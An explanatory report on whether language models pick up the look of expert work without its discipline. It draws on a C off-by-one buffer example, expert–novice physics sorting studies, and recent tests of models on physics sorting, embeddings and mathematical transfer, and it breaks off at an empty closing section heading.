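# Do language models learn the visible style of expert work without its underlying discipline?

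## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including program code, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this mostly from text that people wrote, much of it expert work such as textbooks, legal opinions, medical notes and the source code of operating systems. Its output often looks like expert work too, but that doesn't show whether the model has also learned the discipline that makes expert work reliable.

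Psychologists asked a similar question about people decades ago. In one study, novices sorted physics problems by the objects in them, while experts sorted them by the physical law needed to solve them. This report borrows two terms from that research. A surface feature is anything visible in a problem or a piece of work, such as its objects, wording, layout or variable names. Deep structure is the principle or relation that determines how to solve the problem, or whether the work is sound.

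The difference matters most to people who cannot check the work themselves. A business owner who commissions a payment system but does not read code can judge it by little more than appearance, such as whether the explanation is confident, the files are in order and the comments mention security. These signs are reasonably reliable when a person wrote the code, because learning to write like a careful engineer usually takes years of working among careful engineers, and people tend to pick up the habits along with the style. A language model can learn the style from text alone, so the signs may no longer be reliable. This is already a practical problem, since coding agents now write much of the code that ships, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), a test of whether such code is secure.

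### Style and discipline

In this report, "style" means the visible marks of expert work, such as confident explanation, tidy structure, and comments that mention checks. "Discipline" means the norms an expert follows whether or not anyone asks or looks, such as checking the length of every piece of data before copying it.

Visible style and underlying discipline can each occur without the other. A terse function with one-letter variable names and no comments may check every length it should, while a well-laid-out function with a paragraph of explanation may miss the check that matters most.

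Discipline also doesn't require perfection. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in four other countries warn in *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) that even the most experienced developers write bugs with serious security consequences. One bug therefore reveals little about its author's discipline. A pattern over many tasks reveals more, which is why most of the evidence on language models comes from large sets of test problems. Saying that a model "holds" a norm likewise describes its output over many situations and implies nothing about what the model intends or experiences.

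### Memory safety and the seventeenth byte

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory outside what it is entitled to use at that moment. CISA gives the example of a ten-item list from which software can request item 11 or item −1. Some languages block such requests, and Java, for instance, raises an error for either one. Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026) note in *LLM4C2Rust*, a paper on translating C into the safer language Rust, that C and C++ have no such protection built in. A C program that writes to item 11 will often overwrite whatever is next in memory and keep running.

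The following lines of C copy text into a 16-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The variable `len` holds the number of bytes to copy.

```c
char buf[16];

/* make sure the input fits before copying */
if (len <= 16) {
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    buf[len] = '\0';
}
```

This code looks careful because it has a check before the copy and a comment explaining the check. The last statement is also good practice in itself, because C marks the end of text with a zero byte and the code adds one.

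But C counts from zero, so the buffer's 16 bytes are `buf[0]` to `buf[15]`. When `len` is 16, the copy fills all of them, and the terminating zero goes to `buf[16]`, a seventeenth byte that belongs to something else. The correct check is `len < 16`, which limits the text to 15 bytes and leaves room for the zero. The faulty version works correctly for every length up to 15, so a test with ordinary input will not expose the bug.

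The deep structure here is an arithmetic constraint: the code writes `len + 1` bytes, which must not exceed 16. Without the terminating zero, `len <= 16` would be right. Nobody can judge the check on its own, because its correctness depends on a statement two lines further down.

Programmers call this an off-by-one error. It is common enough to have its own entry, *CWE-193*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of types of software flaw. Each type is a weakness class. Code similar to that above is the first example of what to avoid in *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data*, one of the secure-coding rules for C from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI). In that example, a loop copies characters while `i < n` and then adds the zero, which can land one byte past the end.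 Changing the condition to `i < n - 1` fixes the error.

Such errors can have no visible effect, cause crashes, corrupt data, or let an attacker run code of their choosing. CMU SEI traces a 2021 flaw in sudo, the standard Unix tool for running commands with administrator rights, to a violation of the same rule, though that mistake was in the handling of backslashes.

Out-of-bounds accesses include writing past the end of a buffer and reading past it, and such reads can leak secrets. Two other memory errors come up often in tests of language models. In a use after free, the program returns memory to the system and then keeps using it, although the system may have since given that memory to another part of the program. In a null dereference, the program follows a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) that points to nothing, and usually crashes.

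MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks weakness classes by their part in flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Use after free ranks second with 14 such flaws, out-of-bounds write third with 12, and heap-based buffer overflow, a type of out-of-bounds write, ninth with 6. Together they account for 32 of the 104 flaws counted under the ten classes. Null dereference is not on that list, but it ranks thirteenth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, which also counts flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

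Readers may have seen a much higher figure, repeated by CISA, of about 70 percent. That was the share of Microsoft's published vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 that were memory errors. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) put memory errors at roughly 35 percent of the 90 flaws that Google saw attackers exploit in 2025 before a fix was available. Vander Stoep (2025) reports that the share in Google's Android system fell below 20 percent of all vulnerabilities that year, and credits a strategy of preventing such errors in new code. These figures count different things in different software, so they do not form a single downward trend, but the 70 percent figure is out of date as a general estimate.

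Memory safety also suits the question about style because whether `buf[16]` lies inside the buffer is a matter of fact. The sound and faulty versions differ by one character, so their style is practically the same. Essays and legal advice seldom allow such a clean comparison.

### What training rewards

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols such as `<=`, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. What it minimises is the sum, over all positions, of

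−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The arithmetic is the same, but the text is now a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are examples of the output or behaviour the developer wants the model to reproduce. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a person, another model or a set of automatic tests scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL can take a model beyond the text it was trained on, but it rewards only what the scorer measures. If no test uses an input of exactly 16 bytes, the faulty code above gets the full score.

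Many of the models that write software today work as coding agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes these as language models with tools for exploring the surrounding code, building what they have written, reading the compiler's messages and checking that the program behaves as expected. An agent can therefore check its first draft as an expert would, but it may not use the tools to look for vulnerabilities.

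Training a model to predict expert text rewards whatever improves prediction, whether surface style or underlying principle. Suppose that in expert code half of all checks like the one above use `<` and half use `<=`. A model that cannot tell the cases apart gives each a probability of one half and incurs a loss of one bit (using base-2 logarithms). A model that works out from the earlier lines that a terminating zero is coming can predict `<` and avoid nearly all of that loss. Grasping the principle therefore improves prediction, but only by about one bit in a function of perhaps a hundred tokens. The indentation, the variable names, the comment and the presence of a check are largely predictable from surface features.

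The model may be able to predict even that one bit without doing the arithmetic. If programmers tend to name a buffer `str` when it needs a terminating zero and `data` when it does not, the model can use the name as a cue and make the right prediction for the wrong reason. But the cue works only where programmers follow that habit, while the arithmetic works everywhere, so the principle may be more useful for prediction over a large and varied body of code. The argument from the training objective thus supports neither answer on its own.

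Discipline is also hard to learn from finished text because much of that discipline leaves no trace there. An engineer who checks a length calculation and finds it correct changes nothing in the file. Demonstrations can include such checks, but only if somebody writes them down.

### Three signs of a held norm

Since the training objective does not settle the question, researchers have to test what models do. In published tests, they look for three signs that a model has learned a norm and not just how work that follows it usually looks.

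One sign of underlying discipline is that a model follows an expert norm without being asked. If a prompt asks for "secure code", the model may just be responding to the word "secure", which is itself a surface feature. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* removes that cue. Its 450 tasks, built from 150 real vulnerabilities, ask only for working software and never mention security. Hidden functional tests then check that the code does what the task asked, and hidden security tests check that a known attack on it fails. The strongest of six agents passed both on only about a quarter of the tasks. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* points out that failing a security test guarantees that a vulnerability is present, whereas passing covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include.

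The norm should also hold when the wording changes. In the buffer example, one can rename `len` to `count`, replace the number 16 with a named constant, delete the comment, or write the condition as `!(len > 16)`. None of these edits changes which bytes the program writes, so a model that judged the original unsafe should judge every variant unsafe. Conversely, changing `<=` to `<` barely changes how the code looks but should reverse the verdict.

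Another question is whether the norm carries over to out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike those seen in training. MITRE gives an example that shares the deep structure of the buffer code but little of its surface. The program reads how many "widgets" a user wants, rejects zero and anything above a maximum, reserves room for exactly that many pointers, fills them in, and then writes a null pointer after them to mark the end of the list. The code handles no text and doesn't use the number 16, but its last write also lands one place past the end of the reserved space. Such cases are easy to get slightly wrong, and MITRE's own commentary mentions the error only for a user who requests the maximum. In fact every accepted request overflows, because the program never reserves a place for the null pointer. The widget list is an obviously flawed test item because the catalogue is public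 and a model may well have seen it in pretraining. Showing that a case is really new to a model is one of the harder parts of this research.

A model that fails on one of these signs may still have the knowledge. It may be able to state the rule about terminating zeros but not apply it, because the request seemed to call for a quick prototype, earlier training rewarded short answers, or nothing in the prompt pointed to the rule. People also fail to apply rules they know. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports the agency's finding that a persistent group of avoidable coding errors, including memory-safety failures, lies behind a disproportionate share of real attacks. The industry has known for decades how to avoid the most basic of these errors, and CISA attributes their survival to organisational culture rather than technical difficulty.

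A tester can separate the two explanations by asking the model both to write the code and to review it. If the model finds the extra byte in review but makes the same error when a user asks for a function that copies text, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. If it fails at both, ignorance becomes more likely, though a different question might still have led it to the right answer.

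## How human experts and novices see problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser reported four small studies from the University of Pittsburgh in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), the first of which was the sorting of physics problems. They suspected that people assign a problem to a type almost as soon as they start reading it, and that the type determines what knowledge they use.

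### Sorting by object and sorting by law

The first study compared eight experts, who were advanced PhD students in physics, with eight novices, who were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, the physics of forces and motion. Each participant received 24 problems from a standard textbook on cards and grouped the problems by how they would solve them. They couldn't use pencil and paper, so they had to judge the problems without working them out. They then sorted the cards again, as a check on consistency, and explained their groups.

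Experts and novices made about the same number of groups, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and almost everyone's second sort matched their first. Experts took longer on the first sort, 18 minutes compared with 12 for novices.

Experts and novices differed in which problems they grouped together. Seven of the eight novices paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes, and all eight paired two problems about rotating discs. Six of the eight experts paired a problem about a spring with one about a block on an inclined plane. Those two problems share no obvious objects or keywords, and their equations look different, but both can be solved using conservation of energy. A compressed spring and a block high on a slope both store energy. When that energy is released, it becomes motion or heat from friction, so the solver can compare the total energy at two moments and ignore most of what happens in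 between.

The names people gave their groups follow the same pattern. Eight people sorting 24 problems make 192 placements, and the table lists the four labels on each side that covered the most of them.

| Experts' label | Placements | Novices' label | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law (force = mass × acceleration) | 36 | Angular motion (rotation) | 39 |
| Energy principles | 33 | Springs | 17 |
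| Momentum principles | 30 | Inclined planes | 15 |
| Angular motion (rotation) | 18 | Velocity and acceleration | 11 |

Experts and novices shared only five of the 20 labels that more than one expert or more than one novice used. Still, "angular motion" was among the top four labels for both groups, and it names a kind of movement rather than a physical law. Mason and Singh (2011) later objected in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* that the original analysis took any label from a graduate student as a sign of deep structure.

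In an ordinary textbook, problems with the same objects often need the same law, so sorting by object and sorting by law can produce similar groups. For the second study, Chi and colleagues therefore assembled 20 problems in which objects and laws varied more or less independently. In one pair, a man of mass M₁ descends from a height X while holding a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block of mass M₂. The two problems are identical except for the final question, which is about the tension in the rope in one and the speed at which the man hits the ground in the other.

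The tension T calls for Newton's second law, applied to the man and the block in turn. With g for the acceleration due to gravity and a for the acceleration that man and block share,

M₁g − T = M₁a and T − M₂g = M₂a, so T = 2M₁M₂g / (M₁ + M₂).

The height X plays no part. For the speed v the solver can forget the tension and count energy. If the man starts from rest, he gives up M₁gX on the way down, the block gains M₂gX on the way up, and the difference becomes motion:

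(M₁ − M₂)gX = ½(M₁ + M₂)v².

A solver could also find the speed using forces. The researchers classified such problems by the law that gave the simplest solution in their assistant's judgement. When Mason and Singh asked several physics professors about this, many replied that any grouping based on a correct method is expert-like, whether or not the method is elegant.

The second study reports individual sorters, not group averages. A novice with one mechanics course put two force problems and two energy problems together because there was "always a block of some mass hanging down". He also made a group called "Conservation of Energy" from two problems that mention energy but depend mainly on momentum. The researchers had included these two problems to catch this kind of mistake. They are the study's closest thing to a test of style, because the novice had learned the expert's term and applied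 it wherever it appeared. A fourth-year physics student sorted partly by law and partly by object, with separate groups for force problems with springs and force problems with pulleys. A graduate student used three groups, one for each family of laws, but placed four problems differently from the researchers. A professor differed from them on only one, though he had already spent a long time thinking about how to solve each problem.

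### From the first cue to a principle

In the third study, two experts and two novices each had three minutes per label to say everything they knew about problems of that type. Given the label "inclined plane", one novice described the angle, the block, its mass and the friction in detail, and mentioned a physical law only at the end. An expert started with Newton's laws, the conservation of energy and the conditions under which each applies, then listed much the same physical details as the novice. When the remarks are rewritten as if-then rules, the experts' rules end in a method ("if the plane is smooth, use the conservation of energy"), while the novices' tend to end in a quantity to look for ("if a block is resting on the plane, find its mass"). *Expertise in Problem Solving* (1981) by Chi, Glaser and Rees, a companion report from the same laboratory, also concludes that novices often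 don't know when to use the physics they have learned.

The fourth study comes closest to showing how the experts did it. Two physicists who had often taught mechanics and two novices who had earned an A in the course thought aloud about their "basic approach" to the 20 problems from the second study. The physicists named a law nearly every time and agreed with each other on almost all the problems. The novices either spoke in generalities or started writing equations. When Chi and colleagues asked which features had guided them, the novices mentioned friction, gravity, pulleys and springs. The experts mentioned features that the problem text doesn't state outright, such as a clear "before and after" or the absence of outside forces.

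One of the problems asks how far a spring compresses at most when a block falls onto it from a height. One expert considered conservation of energy as soon as she read about the drop. She then looked for the conditions that law requires, which are a definite start, a definite end and no loss to friction, and settled on it only once she had found them. On average, this expert had a first candidate after reading a fifth of the text. The novice linked "falling" with the formula for weight, F = Mg, and "spring" with the formula for a spring's force, F = −kx, and set the two forces equal. This looks like competent physics, and both formulas are correct, but setting them equal gives the compression at which the forces balance. The block is moving fastest at that point and continues to compress the spring, so the novice's answer is too small.

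Experts also use surface features. In a separate exercise, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, and the experts' words were nearly always a subset of the novices'. The expert made her first guess from "dropped" and "height" as quickly as the novice chose his formula from "spring". Unlike the novice, she then looked for the conditions under which her guess would hold.

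### A result that is hard to repeat

The study has thousands of citations, but researchers have had great trouble reproducing it. In *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) report from an informal survey of physics-education researchers that most attempts fail and that the failures go unpublished. Nobody can repeat the original study exactly, because the researchers discarded most of the problems and only the seven identified in the paper survive. Anyone testing a machine on the task also lacks the full set, so *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) had to use old exam questions in its sorting test of the language model GPT-5 Thinking.

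The choice of problems is part of the explanation. In the 1980s G. Henry Veldhuis, whose work Wolf and colleagues summarise, tested four sets of problems on 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors. One set imitated the original and another used similar textbook problems, but neither gave conclusive results. He arranged the other two as grids, so that a spring problem, for instance, had a version for each law. The professors sorted these problems by law, but the novices' behaviour was more complicated than a simple sort by object.

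Wolf and colleagues ran their own test with 18 professors, 23 novices and 50 problems. They compared people by the problems they put together and ignored the names of the groups. If Xᵢⱼ(r) is the number of groups in which person r placed both problem i and problem j, the distance between persons r and s is

d(r, s) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Xᵢⱼ(r) − Xᵢⱼ(s)|.

The distance between two people's sorts is the number of links between problems that must be added or removed to turn one sort into the other. The largest source of variation in these distances was sorting style, which was unrelated to physics. Some people, whom the researchers call stackers, made a few large groups and often put a problem in more than one, while others, the spreaders, made many small groups. Expertise was the second largest source of variation. The researchers suggest that a sorting task may reflect how a person keeps their office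 or computer folders more than whether they are an expert in physics. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, a conference paper they published the same year, adds that a surprisingly small number of carefully chosen problems can be enough to distinguish experts from novices.

This weakens the original finding without overturning it. Experts can group problems by principle where novices don't, but the size of the gap depends on the problems, so a single score on an arbitrary set means little. This also applies to similar tests of language models.

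Experts and novices also vary within each group. Mason and Singh gave 25 problems to 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors, and counted how often people placed a problem in a group based on the right principle. Students in a calculus-based course, most of them future engineers and scientists, did so for 34 percent of the problems on average. The average was 19 percent in a course without calculus, where most students were headed for health professions. The calculus students overlapped heavily with the graduate students, and the gap between graduate students and professors was larger than the gap between calculus students and graduate students. None of the eight novices in the 1981 study used "Newton's second law" as a label, but 18 percent of one non-calculus class did so for the seven problems that survive from that study.

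Interviews showed that students who label problems by surface features may still know the underlying principles. One student labelled a problem "friction" although he knew that Newton's second law would solve it. He thought "force" was too vague to be useful because so many problems involve forces. Whether people use the principles they know also depends on the task. When Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues had novices work through an expert-style analysis of each problem, answering questions about principles, concepts and procedures, the novices' judgements of similarity became more like those of experts.

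### Experts misled and experts who differ

Surface features can mislead experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked people to decide whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on deep structure, but they did clearly worse when surface similarity was misleading. In a second experiment, among novices with the same amount of training, those who reasoned more from principles sorted problems more like experts and were better at solving them. This is the best evidence here that sorting is related to competence, although the correlation can't show which causes the other.

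The professors in Mason and Singh's study made mistakes too. Some assigned a problem to the wrong law, for instance to work and energy when it needed impulse and momentum. Others named one law when the problem needed two. The researchers think the professors relied on what they already knew about familiar kinds of problem instead of reasoning through the one in front of them. When the researchers asked some of them to look again or outline a solution, those professors corrected themselves.

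Not all experts sort problems by principle. *Expertise and the organization of knowledge* (Smith, 1992) compared three groups: university teachers of genetics, students, and genetic counsellors, who advise patients about inherited conditions. The teachers sorted problems almost entirely by principle. The counsellors, though also experts, sorted much as the students did, by what a problem states and what it asks for, but they paid attention to solution techniques rather than exact wording. Smith's explanation is that people organise knowledge around what they do with it every day. An earlier account, *Knowledge Structures and the Nature of Expertise in Classical Genetics* (1990), concludes that one discipline can contain more than one kind of expertise.

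So people who sort problems by surface features aren't necessarily bad at their jobs. A genetic counsellor starts with known facts about a family and a question to answer, so sorting problems by knowns and unknowns may be more useful for that work than sorting them by the laws of inheritance. Nearly all the physics experts, by contrast, were academics or future academics, and naming the principle behind a textbook exercise is close to their usual work.

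### What programmers expect code to look like

Studies of programmers found a similar contrast. Beth Adelson (1981), in *Problem Solving and the Development of Abstract Categories in Programming Languages*, tested recall instead of sorting. She showed novices and experts lines of code in scrambled order and asked them to recall as many as they could. People tend to recall together the items they have grouped mentally, so the order of recall shows how they grouped the lines. Novices grouped lines by syntax, meaning the kind of statement, while experts grouped lines that worked together as parts of one program. Electronics technicians behave similarly, according to a study that *Expertise in Problem Solving* describes. Skilled technicians redrew circuit diagrams from memory by function, such as amplifiers and filters, while beginners relied more on which parts were close together on the page.

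But part of the experts' advantage depends on convention. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) proposed that expert programmers know two things that beginners don't. They know plans, which are standard fragments of code for common jobs such as keeping a running total, and they know unwritten rules about how to combine and present those plans. For instance, a variable called `max` should hold the largest value so far. A program that uses the name for the smallest value will still run correctly, but it will mislead a reader who relies on the rule. In their experiments, experts lost much of their advantage over novices when the code broke such conventions.

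*Expertise in Problem Solving* also describes a parallel from chess. After seeing a position from a game for five seconds, masters could reconstruct it far better than novices. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, masters did as badly as everyone else, because their skill depended on patterns that occur in real games.

In both cases conventional appearance helped the experts. Conventions let an experienced reader take in a page of code quickly, and most code that looks normal does what it appears to do. But they also lead readers to see partly what they expect. A length check directly above a copy is a very conventional pattern in C, so an experienced reviewer may recognise it, assume the boundary is right, and never count to the seventeenth byte. This is an inference, since Soloway and Ehrlich tested code that looked odd, not code that looked normal but was wrong. It is consistent,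 though, with the professors who chose a familiar law and had to look again.

Misleading names throw off human experts too, so a model's errors after a variable is renamed do not by themselves show that it reads problems like a novice. A fairer comparison would measure how much performance drops and whether it recovers on a second look.

### Organising knowledge and keeping a norm

A sorting task measures which similarities a person notices, which lets researchers infer something about how the person's knowledge is organised. Some studies, such as *Using the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Changes in Conceptual Expertise*, equate conceptual expertise in a subject with a more expert-like organisation of knowledge about it. This organisation matters because someone who associates the right principle with the right kind of problem is more likely to think of it when it is needed. However,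 Mason and Singh caution that a person who sorts a problem correctly may still be unable to set out the steps of its solution.

The sorting task does not test discipline. The participants in 1981 were not allowed to solve the problems, had no deadline, and were told which kind of similarity to look for. An engineer asked to "copy this text into that buffer" has to recognize, without being told, that the task involves counting bytes.

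Suppose a programmer sorting code fragments groups the 16-byte buffer with MITRE's widget list because both need one extra place for an end marker. An expert would sort them this way. The grouping shows that the programmer understands what the two have in common, but not that they count the places every time, even after writing dozens of functions that day.

Conversely, a programmer who sorts the fragments by variable name might still write safe code for years, having learned from a strict supervisor always to write `<` in such checks and never `<=`, without knowing why. The habit protects every text buffer. Where no end marker is needed, it doesn't damage memory, but it wrongly rejects input that would have fitted exactly. It also doesn't help with the widget list, where the fault is not in the check. Testing whether a person keeps a norm requires looking at work done under ordinary conditions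 and including some tasks in which the usual habit gives the wrong answer.

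## Sorting, transfer and definition tests given to language models

### GPT-5 sorts two physics exams

In August 2025, Gerd Kortemeyer of ETH Zurich, who had co-written the 2012 study on how hard the human result is to repeat, gave the physics sorting task to GPT-5 Thinking for *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*. He uploaded 60 multiple-choice questions from two of his old final exams in a single batch and asked the model, as in the original study, to sort them by how similar their solutions were. The questions don't come from a textbook and the exam software had randomised them, so he thinks the model is unlikely to have seen them in this form.

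GPT-5 sorted the questions into 18 groups. The largest were forces and Newton's laws (eight questions), circuits (six) and optics (six), and one group held a single administrative question with no physics in it. The published table omits number 7 of the second exam, so it covers only 59 of the 60 questions. Kortemeyer calls the outcome "not novice-like", since the groups follow topics that matter for the solution rather than the kind of category a novice would use, such as "car problem".

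That verdict is fair but limited. The groups read much like the chapter headings of an introductory textbook, and a model that sorted the questions only by their objects would produce many of them, because nearly every question with a resistor needs circuit laws. The exams were not designed to separate objects from laws, unlike the Veldhuis grids that Wolf and colleagues describe. Kortemeyer also reports only one run of one model, with no human sort of the same questions for comparison.

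An elevator problem in the same paper is a better test of whether surface features mislead the model. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an elevator of 815 kg while the cable pulls upward with 9,410 newtons. What does the scale show? What would it show on the Moon, with the same pull? And what would it show on Earth if a 12 kg toddler took the woman's place? Let m be the person's mass, M the total mass, T the pull of the cable and g the acceleration due to gravity. The elevator accelerates at a = T/M − g, so the scale has to push with

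N = m(g + a) = mT/M.

Gravity cancels, so the woman's reading is 645 newtons in both places. The toddler's reading is 137 newtons. This is more than a fifth of the woman's reading (129 newtons), even though the toddler has a fifth of her mass, because the total mass has changed too. GPT-5 avoided both errors by working with symbols before putting in numbers. When Kortemeyer told it to "act like an undergraduate student", its prose became more casual but its method hardly changed. This is only one problem, though, and Kortemeyer had written about it in 2016, so it may have been in the model's training data.

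GPT-5 also gave the expert answer to every scored item on a survey of attitudes towards physics, all five times it took the survey. Kortemeyer treats this as a learned pattern of responses rather than a sign of belief. Experts' opinions about how to study physics are probably among the easiest parts of expertise to learn from text.

*PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) produced a less favorable result. It is a set of 380 new problems that a physicist can solve in a few lines with the right principle. One shows a square grid of 25 points joined by identical resistors, with one corner at zero volts, the opposite corner at V and a third corner at V/2. The task is to find the other points at V/2. By symmetry, every point on the diagonal through the third corner is at V/2. A solver who misses the symmetry has to work through equations for 22 unknown voltages.

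The seven models tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not reach the accuracy Xu and colleagues consider satisfactory. Models built for long reasoning used around 10,000 tokens per problem and the others around 1,000, compared with roughly 100 for a physicist. Token counts are a crude measure, since a long answer may contain the shortcut followed by pages of checking. All seven models are also older than GPT-5. It may also matter that Kortemeyer's instruction told the model to look for similar solutions, while the plain version of the *PhySense* prompt gave no hint that a shortcut existed.

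### Twenty sentences about a Carnot engine

Search engines and other software often compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. If x and y are the embeddings of two texts, the usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

s = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

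which is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer tried this on 20 sentences about the Carnot engine in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026). A Carnot engine is an idealised machine that takes heat from a hot source, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Five of the sentences were correct and worded differently from one another. The other 15 were near-copies, three for each correct sentence, and each contained one of three mistakes. The table shows how the mistakes affect an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin (227 and 27 °C), where T_H is the hot temperature and T_C the cold one.

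| Version | Share of heat turned into work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − T_C/T_H, in kelvin | 40% |
| Wrong temperature scale | 1 − T_C/T_H, in °C | 88% |
| Ratio upside down | 1 − T_H/T_C | −67% |
| Waste heat mistaken for work | T_C/T_H | 60% |

The embedding of each of the five correct sentences lay next to those of its own three flawed copies. This pattern was clearest after the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 embeddings, which removes what the sentences have in common. If the embeddings reflected the physics, the correct sentences would lie close together, or at least the sentences with the same mistake would. The researchers conclude that embeddings behave like novices in this limited respect.

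The paper's main study supports the same conclusion. The researchers took 992 handwritten solutions from a thermodynamics exam, had a language model transcribe them in five ways, and embedded the transcriptions using nine methods. They then checked whether solutions with similar embeddings had received similar marks. The highest rank correlation was 0.198, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

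This result is weak evidence about models that reason in text. An embedding model converts a sentence into one vector in a single pass, so it cannot put in 500 and 300 and work out that the engine would have to do a negative amount of work, which is impossible. Nobody told it to sort by physics, either. Its training places texts that people use in similar contexts close together, and someone searching for "Carnot engine" would probably want all 20 sentences. The embeddings may still contain information about which sentences are wrong, in a component too small to change the angle between them much. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer note that a classifier trained on marked examples might do better, and they cite earlier work in which language models asked to grade students' solutions applied the marking criteria.

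The result matters more for tools that rely on embeddings. The correct and faulty versions of the 16-byte buffer would presumably have almost the same embedding, so software that searches for code similar to a known bug could easily return the repaired version as well.

The Carnot test used one embedding model and sentences that the researchers had written so that similar wording did not mean similar physics. It shows that wording can outweigh physics, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary text.

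### Training on the same topic or the same method

Sorting and similarity tests examine a finished model. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) changed the training instead. Suppose a developer wants a model to improve at one type of probability problem but has no worked examples of that type. Is it better to train on other probability problems that need a different method, or on problems from another field that need the same method?

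The main experiment crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), with two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting. Invariant reasoning means finding something that never changes. For example, if you write the numbers 1 to 10 on a board and repeatedly replace two of them with their sum, the last number left is always 55, because the total stays the same. Double counting means counting one thing in two ways. If every guest at a party reports how many hands they shook, the reports add up to an even number, because two guests count each handshake.

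Two topics and two methods give four cells, each with 500 problems. The researchers took one cell as the target and trained one copy of a model on the cell with the same method and another copy on the cell with the same topic. Neither copy saw any problem from the target cell. If A(source → target) is the percentage of target problems that a model answers correctly after training on the source, the contrast is

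δ = A(same method → target) − A(same topic → target).

Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 28.4 percent of a set of probability problems that use invariants before it received extra training. After training on combinatorics problems that use the same method, it solved 37.3 percent. After training on probability problems that use a different method, double counting, it solved only 21.9 percent, which was worse than before the extra training. The difference between the two trained results is 15.4 points, or 15.5 in the paper, which subtracts before rounding.

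One cell alone proves little, because the combinatorics examples might simply have been better written. So each cell took a turn as the target:

| Target for Qwen3-4B | Before training | Same method | Same topic | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariant | 28.4% | 37.3% | 21.9% | +15.5 |
| Probability, double counting | 45.2% | 44.9% | 38.5% | +6.3 |
| Combinatorics, invariant | 28.8% | 50.8% | 22.9% | +27.9 |
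| Combinatorics, double counting | 28.0% | 37.1% | 22.0% | +15.1 |

The rotation removes any general advantage of one cell over another. Let u stand for how good a cell is as training material, whatever the target, with P and C for the topics and I and D for the methods. In the order of the table, u contributes to the four contrasts

(u_CI − u_PD) + (u_CD − u_PI) + (u_PI − u_CD) + (u_PD − u_CI) = 0.

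Each cell is added once and subtracted once, so good or bad material cannot by itself produce a positive average. That average is 16.2 points for Qwen and ranges from 8.2 to 16.2 across five models with four to eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with a mean of 10.8. A second experiment, using 800 problems, crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods and gave a mean of 14.3. In all 40 combinations of model and target, examples that used the same method helped more than examples on the same topic. In a smaller check, increasing the number of examples from 150 to 450 raised the average gain from the same method from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from the same topic stayed around 2.

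Problems with the same method may also look more alike. To check this, Goudarzi and colleagues found the most similar problem statement in each source for each target problem. Average embedding similarity was higher for the same topic than for the same method, at 0.739 versus 0.705 in the first experiment and 0.727 versus 0.544 in the second. The Carnot result makes this check more convincing, because a measure that follows wording is well suited to detecting surface resemblance.

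Resemblance could, however, have contributed to the result for invariant problems in combinatorics. Their nearest match from another cell shared the method slightly more often than the topic (53 percent against 47), and they also showed the largest advantage for the same method, 19.5 points on average. Resemblance can hardly explain the second experiment, where same-topic problems looked much more alike and the advantage of the same method was even larger.

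A more serious gap is that these measures cover the problem statements, while the models trained on worked solutions. Two solutions that use an invariant may share phrases and layout as well as logic. For example, both might open by naming the quantity that stays fixed. The scoring was based only on final answers, so it can't show whether a model followed the method or learned a useful template for starting.

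The problems are also tidier than real ones. A language model wrote them and then solved each one eight more times without being told which method to use. The researchers kept a problem only if three other models agreed on the method used in those solutions. Many real problems can be solved by several methods, and the advantage may be smaller for those. Finally, the models scored low before training. Llama-3-8B initially solved at most 2.2 percent of the problems in any cell of the main experiment, and Goudarzi and colleagues warn that such scores partly reflect the format of the answers. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two sources, but the size of the effect may differ in today's largest models.

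### Defining a concept and using it

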